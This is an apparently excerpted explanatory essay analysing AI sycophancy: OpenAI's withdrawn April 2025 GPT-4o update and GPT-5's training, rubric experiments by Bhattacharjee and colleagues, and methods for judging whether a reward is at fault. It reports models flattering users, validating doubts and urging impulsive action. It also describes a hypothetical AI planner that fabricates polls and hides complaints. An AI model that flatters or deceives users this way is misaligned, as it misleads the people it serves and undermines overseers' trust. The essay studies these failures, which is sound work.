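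Suppose a model trained perfectly on OpenAI's Model Spec opens its answers with compliments for users who like them. This is not a failure under the Model Spec, but under Anthropic's constitution it is flattery, and the reward was at fault. It would be odd to use Anthropic's document to establish what OpenAI intended, but a user choosing between the two companies' assistants might reasonably judge both by the stricter document. More such documents are appearing, including rules that Microsoft published in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

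Two people who both accept the Spec could still score the same reply differently. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. With the beginner's poem, honesty is a reason to mention the broken meter, but care may be a reason to wait.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

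OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. As with earlier updates, the company had tested many small changes separately, found that each looked beneficial, and then combined them. According to OpenAI, the changes included better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT has learned about a user in earlier conversations) and fresher data.

The change to user feedback added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general.

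OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update, and they don't quite match. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a regular part of teaching models to apply the Model Spec, and blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of May 2 describes the clicks as an additional reward signal that came with this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, but the first account suggests that OpenAI gave an old signal too much weight, while the second suggests that the signal was new.

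Before the launch, the new model's results on OpenAI's automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their clicks, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

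OpenAI then gave users' apparent approval more weight than a few testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as the company expected. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

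The update failed by the standards of the Model Spec. The model probably didn't lack the ability to meet them, since its previous version had given more balanced answers. OpenAI's own diagnosis suggests that the reward was the cause. The company already counted agreement with the Spec as something its reward signals should measure, so the reference reward was probably part of the training mixture but had too little influence.

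Judged by user ratings in the A/B test, the model did not fail and OpenAI was right to launch it. These ratings are not conclusive evidence of what users wanted. The test group was small, and OpenAI also looked at user feedback in the two days before it changed course. People may like a few flattering answers in a test and tire of them over a weekend. Still, the signals available on launch day favored the new model. When OpenAI called the launch a mistake, it put its own rules and its testers' judgement above those signals.

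In the first account, OpenAI announced that it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would have been yet another reference reward. It would help if users came to regret the flattery, but a user who gradually learns to enjoy constant validation could be satisfied for years with an assistant that breaks the Spec's rules every day.

### Why the rollback was not a clean retraining test

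The flattery went away when OpenAI restored the earlier model, but this was not a retraining test because OpenAI did not train anything again. The rollback reversed the new reward signal along with every other change in the update, some of which affected the training data or the information the model had about its users. The retraining test keeps the training situations fixed so that only the reward can explain the result.

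An invented example shows why the combination matters. Suppose the starting model flatters in 30% of its answers, and let $\beta = 5$, as in the poem example. The primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one. The clicks score it 0.4 higher, or 1.0 higher when the model can use memory to work out what this user likes to hear. If the developer adds the clicks to the reward, the clicks get half of the weight.

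| Training setup | Average reward gap for flattery | Flattery after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −0.50 | 3% |
| Primary reward only, with memory | −0.50 | 3% |
| Clicks added, without memory | −0.05 | 25% |
| Clicks added, with memory | +0.25 | 60% |

Memory alone has no effect here, and the clicks alone still leave flattery below its starting rate, so a developer who tested each change separately might accept both. Together, however, they double the starting rate of flattery. Going back from the last row to the first removes the increase, but it doesn't show how much of it came from the reward.

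To run the retraining test with the Model Spec as the reference, OpenAI would have had to restart the update's training from the beginning, keep the new data and memory, and reward answers only for how well they followed the Spec. The restored model is a poor substitute for the model this would have produced, because OpenAI had trained it on an older mixture of signals. An easier experiment would have removed only the clicks from the new mixture. If the flattery had then disappeared, the clicks would have been necessary for it, though perhaps not sufficient.

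### GPT-5 and the complaints that it was cold

OpenAI came closer to training on a written rule with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the system card, the technical report released with the model, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

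We would expect this result if GPT-4o's reward had been at fault, but it isn't proof, because GPT-5 was a new model and much besides the reward had changed. OpenAI had also trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score and then reported a sycophancy score. If both scores miss the same kinds of flattery, the model could have learned those kinds. The results from real traffic are more reassuring than those from the fixed conversations, because users wrote the messages in real traffic.

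Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and curt compared with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT's menu at launch. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. About a week after launch it made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question", and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

The Model Spec then in force required warmth as well as forbidding sycophancy, so this was not simply a conflict between the Spec and users who wanted flattery. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 edition, describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". If GPT-5 was as cold as its critics said, it broke that rule while obeying the one on sycophancy. A reward that scores only sycophancy does not penalize a curt answer. On this reading, the reward was again at fault, because it covered too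 little of the Spec.

The October 2026 edition would probably lead to a different verdict. If style should adapt to what people prefer, whether a curt answer is a good one depends on whether the user wants warmth. OpenAI had already raised this issue in its first account of the GPT-4o episode, which said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could capture every preference. It planned to let users choose among several personalities.

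Whether a developer can add warmth without adding sycophancy is an empirical question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher which found that training language models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI's report about GPT-5 suggests that a small adjustment doesn't have to have this effect. The two companies' rules may also differ on compliments like "Good question", which the constitution would allow only if the question was good.

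### How a written value becomes a reward

To train a model to follow a document, a developer needs a judge to read each answer and score how well it complies. The judge is often another language model working from a rubric, a list of grading criteria. Problems can arise when the developer turns the document into a rubric, even if the values in the document are good.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with the 20 values they had judged likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, after screening 3,602 that earlier research had identified in real conversations with AI. They then prompted Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, to write a rubric for judging answers by each value. The prompt did not mention sycophancy.

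Several rubrics nevertheless rewarded sycophancy. The one for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". The one for social harmony had the judge reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Few people would object to supportiveness in a company's published values. A good friend can be supportive while disagreeing, but the supportiveness rubric defined support as agreement.

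The researchers trained Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each of these 20 rubrics and on each of 20 that suppressed the same values by putting their opposites first, and once more with a neutral judge. The training method, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

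Here $\mu_r$ is the group's average score, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of its scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes an answer more likely if its $\hat A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

After 1,000 training steps, the researchers gave the models test messages written to invite agreement, most of which contained claims that didn't deserve it. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% under the emphasized rubrics, 37.89% under the neutral judge and 36.93% under the suppressed rubrics. Every emphasized rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than its suppressed partner. The largest difference, 5.98 percentage points, was for supportiveness, whose rubric explicitly called for validation.

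The consistency of this result is more impressive than its size. The judge that scored the training answers was not the grader that measured sycophancy afterwards, and the grader never saw the rubrics. The wording of a rubric therefore changed behavior that a separate test could detect. When a developer trains on written rules, the reward can differ from the published document without anyone intending it. The reward would then be at fault by the standard of the document, even though the model had learned the behavior that the rubric rewarded.

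However, most of the inappropriate agreement remained under every rubric. Its average rate under the suppressed rubrics was about 93% of its rate under the emphasized ones. This doesn't yet show that the reward hardly matters or that the model has learned the wrong goal, mainly because none of the 41 training runs used the reference reward. A judge who dislikes supportiveness might reward coldness toward true and false claims alike, and the neutral judge wasn't told to penalize inappropriate agreement either. Testing which goal the model learned would have required training it on a rubric that scored inappropriate agreement itself.

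The training may also have been too short. The difference between emphasized and suppressed rubrics was 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so it was still growing when training stopped. The method makes it hard to remove a strong habit quickly, because it compares a model's answers only with one another. If a model agrees with a certain claim 95% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight will agree with it about 66% of the time, and in those cases there is no disagreement to reward.

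The model may also not have known which claims were wrong, and the verdict for those messages would then be lack of ability. A model can avoid agreeing with such messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 14 larger or commercial models and found sycophancy rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. But a 3-billion-parameter model knows much less than the best of these, and the experiment did not check separately whether it could recognize each wrong claim.

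The learned goal might still partly explain the remaining agreement. The test messages were deliberately harder to disagree with than the training prompts, which came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Even a model trained on the right rubric might learn to correct ordinary users and still give in to insistent ones. The remaining agreement would be evidence of a flaw in the learned goal only if we found that the model could recognize the bad claims and that its training had favored correcting users who made them.

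### Can a company that profits from pleased users set the standard?

The companies that write these rules also make money when people enjoy their products and come back. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side. A critic could therefore suspect that a developer will write rules that permit profitable flattery, or write strict rules and train on something else. OpenAI acknowledges its own interests in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm.

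The suspicion that a company trains on something other than its rules is easier to investigate, because outsiders can compare the published rules with the model's answers. One of the October 2026 rules forbids the model to guess which viewpoint is wanted from what people seem to want to hear. That rule is very easy to test, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had already run an experiment close to the one needed. They gave the 14 models a paragraph describing the user, followed by a message from that user making a doubtful claim. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by 6.97 percentage points on average. Describing someone other than the user had little effect, so the models seem to have been responding to who the user was.

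The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The tested models are older than the October 2026 rule, so these figures don't show that OpenAI has broken it. Anyone could repeat the experiment on its current models, though. The study used invented users and messages designed to elicit agreement, so it is better for comparing models than for estimating how often real users encounter the problem.

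Publishing a standard can also lead companies to report their own failures. The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of the conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. These are failures under Claude's constitution, which tells it not to flatter people, and a company concerned only with appearances would have had little reason to publish them.

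Outsiders can't see the training reward, though. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that some of its commitments concern the intent behind training and go beyond directly measurable behavior. One is to optimize for users' benefit and not for revenue or time spent on the site. A test may show that a model flatters people, but to tell whether the company made a mistake or wanted to keep its customers, an outsider would also need access to the reward signals and their weights. OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update named some of its signals but gave no weights.

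The suspicion that the rules themselves are too lenient is harder to test. Publishing the rules at least lets people argue with them, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. Mowshowitz objects that the new edition plays down kindness and love of humanity, which the company had treated as matters of style. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* warns that flattery is dangerous partly because of how it changes the user, which is a problem for any rule that defers to what users want. Critics like these need a standard other than the developer's rules, since a model could follow every rule and still deserve the criticism.

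A company can also change its rules to fit its model. If an assistant opens too many answers with compliments, the developer can either retrain it or reclassify compliments as style and let users' preferences decide. Reclassifying them makes the same behavior count as a success instead of a failure, without any training. OpenAI dates the editions of its Model Spec, so critics can at least notice such a change and judge a model by the edition in force when the company trained it.

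## Reaching a verdict without agreement on the reference reward

Accuracy, annotators' approval, users' judgement and the developer's rules all have serious defenders as the reference reward, and they lead to different verdicts on the same flattering answers. A developer who must decide whether to retrain an assistant can't wait for that dispute to end. The developer can state which reference each verdict uses, act only on verdicts that hold under every reasonable reference, or appeal to what people would endorse if fully informed. Users and groups could also choose their own references, and some evidence of sycophancy doesn't require a complete reference.

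### Naming the reference in every verdict

The most modest option is to say "the reward was at fault relative to the magazine editors' judgement" instead of "the reward was at fault". In the poem example, the assistant that agrees 54% of the time fails by the editors' standard but passes by the annotators'.

A user who followed bad advice and asks what went wrong may find it evasive to hear that the answer depends on the reference reward. A company could also exploit this by reporting only the reference reward under which its model passes.

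But even a relative verdict includes a prediction. "At fault relative to the editors' judgement" implies that if the developer trains again from the same start on the editors' judgement, agreement will fall from 54% to almost nothing. Someone who thinks the editors are snobs can still check this. The verdict doesn't settle whether the assistant ought to satisfy editors or beginners, and no training run could. As Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken.

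A developer can prevent selective quotation more easily, by naming the reference reward before measuring anything and publishing the verdicts under the main alternatives too. But the developer still has to decide whether to retrain, and if the verdicts conflict, publishing them doesn't determine which one to act on.

### Verdicts that all reasonable references share

Suppose a user writes that twice the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is safe, and the assistant agrees. The answer is inaccurate and goes against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. Annotators who know the limit would reject it, although a confident answer might persuade some who don't. A user who ended up in hospital would rate it very badly in hindsight. Only the user's immediate rating is likely to favor the answer, and that rating depends on a false belief about the drug.

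Gabriel's paper helps explain why agreement is easier here. Disagreement about what makes a life go well is relatively narrow, and most people accept that physical health is part of it. Gabriel also borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different religious or philosophical reasons. Similarly, an annotator may reject the painkiller answer because it is false, while a developer may reject it because it is dangerous.

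People who agree that the answer was a failure may still disagree about its cause. Suppose the developer had trained on annotators' approval, and retraining on accuracy would remove the bad advice. The reward would then be at fault if accuracy is the reference. If the reference is annotators' approval, retraining would repeat the original run and probably leave the bad advice in place, so the test would place the fault in the learned goal. The only conclusion common to both is that the model failed at something it was able to do.

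Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a sister, and the assistant replies that the user has nothing to apologize for. Accuracy settles little here, and the other standards don't produce a shared verdict. The user probably likes the answer, and the sister wouldn't. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. The companies' rules would count against the answer if the model gave it only because the user hoped for it, but perhaps not if the model honestly thought the user was right.

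Requiring unanimity is a serious weakness because it produces no verdict in many of the most disputed cases, which leaves the assistant in use. The result also depends on who decides which references are reasonable, since adding one lenient reference could clear almost any assistant. Carroll and colleagues ran into a similar problem with ParetoUD, which often permitted only inaction because every standard had to accept the result.

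A defender can reply that the references don't have to agree on the whole answer. Most would penalize the assistant for inventing a motive for the sister, even if they score the apology differently. Finding that they differ on the apology is also useful, because it shows the developer that collecting more ratings won't resolve the dispute.

The developer can exclude a reference as unreasonable only for a stated reason that also applies in other cases. One such reason is that a rating depends on a factual mistake that the rater would want corrected. This excludes the user's immediate approval of the painkiller answer, but not the user's wish for support after the quarrel, which may not involve any mistake.

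### What people would endorse if fully informed

Setting aside ratings that depend on mistakes is a step toward an idealized reference, which is what people would endorse if they had all the relevant facts. Gabriel's paper lists this as one of six possible goals for an AI system.

| Goal | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally says | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
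| Expressed intentions | What the user means | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behavior suggests they prefer | People choose things that harm them or others, and may have learned to expect too little |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct the observed preferences, and informed people can still want harmful things |
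| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | People's interests conflict, and something can be in a person's interest but wrong |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Someone has to choose the values and justify their right to do so |

A thumbs-up on a flattering answer is a revealed preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that such preferences are not enough, since they may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to poor circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats all preferences as evidence of people's values, not as the target. On that view, the annotators' 55% preference for agreeing with the poet is evidence that they value something, perhaps kindness, and the developer still has to work out what.

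Google DeepMind sets out a demanding version of the informed standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The goal is for human feedback on an AI system's answer to be as good as it would be if the human understood all the system's reasons for the answer and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. Knowing the reasons matters a great deal when judging flattery. An encouraging comment on a poem can look fine by itself, but a rater who knew that the model had judged the poem weak and praised it because the user sounded hopeful would probably mark the comment down.

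No actual rater meets this standard, so the paper proposes using AI systems to help raters. In *debate*, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a human judges. The experiments the paper reviews had mixed results, and some found no significant benefit.

A deeper problem is who decides what people would endorse. The same paper imagines an AI system that plans a city in which every neighborhood has the layout the system considers best. It fabricates polls, hides complaints, and believes that residents would agree "if they knew better". One possible explanation in the paper is that the system knows people would object even with all the relevant information. A developer could be wrong in the same way when claiming that users would, on reflection, approve of an assistant's praise or its bluntness, and the users would have no chance to object.

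Idealizing honestly may not produce a single answer either. The magazine editors and the writing teachers were equally well informed about the poem but still disagreed. Gabriel's paper takes a similar point from the philosopher David Hume, who held that someone with full information and sound reasoning could still have any goal, including a harmful one.

The best reply is to test as much of the idealization as possible on real people. A developer could show raters an answer containing praise, then show them evidence of why the model gave it, and record how many change their rating. If nearly all withdraw their approval of the praise, the developer has good evidence that they had approved it by mistake. If they remain divided, the developer should report the division instead of guessing how further reflection would resolve it.

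This works less well when the problem is not a lack of information. Gabriel's paper quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with little opportunity or hope may become reconciled to deprivation. A user who has come to enjoy constant validation might learn why the assistant gives it and still want more.

### Letting users and groups choose

OpenAI moved toward personal choice after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. It planned to offer several personalities and let users shape ChatGPT's behavior with real-time feedback, and it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults. If each user chooses the reference reward, one user can ask for blunt criticism of poems and another for encouragement. The assistant then fails a user only when it departs from that user's choice.

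Researchers on *pluralistic alignment*, which tries to make AI systems serve people with different values, have proposed versions for groups. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, discuss three of them:

- An Overton-pluralistic system covers the range of reasonable views. After the quarrel, it might give the case for apologizing and the case for waiting.
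- A steerable system adopts a chosen set of values, such as a religious ethic of forgiveness.
- A distributional system expresses views in the proportions in which a population holds them. If 60% of people would advise an apology, so would the system in 60% of conversations.

A group could also vote on a single default, but the choice of voting rule can determine which answer wins, as the Borda count example showed.

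Vishwarupe and colleagues object that a system can look pluralistic overall while flattering everyone. Suppose half of users hold one view on a moral question and half hold the opposite. An assistant that ignored the user's opinion and picked a side by coin flip would defend each view in half of its conversations. So would an assistant that always agreed with the user. A test of the overall proportions would give the same result for both, even though the agreeable assistant never objects to a user's view.

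Information about the user can be enough to push a model in this direction. In the personalization study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by the 6.97 points already mentioned.

Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. When the researchers added 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of chat without a profile, chat about unrelated science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, but personal conversation raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when it was someone else's. Placing the long technical chat between the matching profile and the message weakened the profile's effect, leaving the rate only 2.42 points above its original level.

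A personal reward model could have a more lasting effect, because it would shape the training itself. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Defenders of personal choice can answer that describing a user is different from letting the user choose. The profiles described users but were not settings through which users requested agreement. Claude 4.6 Opus's rate hardly rose, so a model can be given a good deal of information about a user without deferring much more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers summarize profiles differently, or leave them out, when a task calls for correction.

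The figure of 6.97 points also depends on a reference reward. The researchers decided which agreement was inappropriate, and someone who took each user's immediate pleasure as the standard might count part of the increase as an improvement. A defender of personal choice who wants to call the increase a failure has to place some limits on what users can choose. A user could set how blunt the assistant is about poems, but not whether it confirms a dangerous dose. These limits would most naturally come from the verdicts that all reasonable references share.

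Vishwarupe and colleagues would instead regulate how an assistant handles disagreement. It should present a contested view as one among several, point out conflicts between values, and change its position for reasons such as new evidence, not because the user insists. In a small test, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to follow users' views on contested questions and scored poorly on principled revision. But scoring principled revision requires a definition of "principled", and they acknowledge that people can dispute whose definition to use.

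### Evidence that needs no complete reference

Sharma and colleagues' feedback test avoids much of this dispute. The researchers added a line to the prompt in which the user said they liked, disliked, wrote or did not write the argument, poem or solution. GPT-4 judged whether the assistant's comment was more positive than its comment on the same text without that line. If 85% of comments were more positive with a favorable line and 35% with an unfavorable one, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The assistants gave more positive feedback when users said they had written the text.

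Editors, teachers and mathematicians may disagree about how good a text is, but its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. Any reward based only on the text's quality therefore counts against the shift, and nobody has to decide which of those rewards is correct. A reward for the user's pleasure doesn't, because authors usually enjoy praise of their own poems more than praise of a stranger's.

The same comparison can help find the cause. Suppose the starting model praises a weak poem 50% of the time when the user wrote it and 30% of the time when the user didn't. The odds of praise are then 2.33 times as high when the user wrote the poem. If the reward gap between praise and frankness is the same in both cases, ideal training multiplies both odds by the same factor, so this ratio stays at 2.33 even if praise becomes very rare.

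If that ratio grows during training, either the reward favored praising authors or the model learned to do so for some other reason. The developer could tell which by retraining on ratings from annotators who can't see who wrote the text. If the ratio no longer grew, the original reward would be at fault by every standard that considers only the text. This partial retraining test wouldn't require anyone to settle how good the poem is.

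However, authorship can be a good reason to change tone. A teacher may speak more gently to a poem's author without thinking any better of the poem, and a measure of how positive a comment is can't distinguish a gentler tone from a higher opinion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* would not call the gentler tone sycophantic unless the model's independent judgement had suffered. A test can avoid this problem by comparing assessments instead of tone, for example by asking for a grade or asking whether a proof is valid, which doesn't depend on who wrote it.

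Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, apply a similar method to quarrels. They gave six models posts from the "AITA" community and added a line suggesting either that the poster was at fault or that the poster wasn't. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

$$S=\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{model blames the poster}\mid\text{line suggests blame})}{P(\text{model blames the poster}\mid\text{line suggests no blame})}$$

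A score of 0 means the suggestion made no difference. The averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, so these models were roughly 1.3 and 3.3 times as likely to blame the poster when the added line suggested it. This shift is evidence of a fault even though nobody has established who was right in the quarrels. A low score is less informative, since a model that absolved every poster would also score 0.

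Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training on such comparisons. Their reward would score answers to related prompts together, giving 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. They consider the objection that someone must still decide which prompts should get the same answer, and reply that judging consistency is often easier than specifying a good answer. This is convincing when the prompts are about a proof, but less so when they are about a quarrel, because the user's certainty may reflect details missing from the story. *Resist and Update* (2026) likewise requires a model's answer to change with permitted evidence and stay the same under forbidden pressure, so someone has to decide what counts as permitted evidence and what counts as forbidden pressure.

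A model could also become consistent by giving only bland, cautious answers. Pres and colleagues therefore suggest combining consistency with ordinary rewards for helpfulness, but the developer must again decide whose idea of helpfulness to use.

Results from consistency training are mixed. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), two such methods raised a small Gemma model's score for avoiding sycophancy from 48.9% to 61.7% and 64.0%. Direct preference optimization reached 72.0%. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested seven consistency methods on models built to have particular faults. Sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 comparisons, and it tended to increase overall. This may be because a model trained to be consistent with its own answers also keeps the flattery in them.
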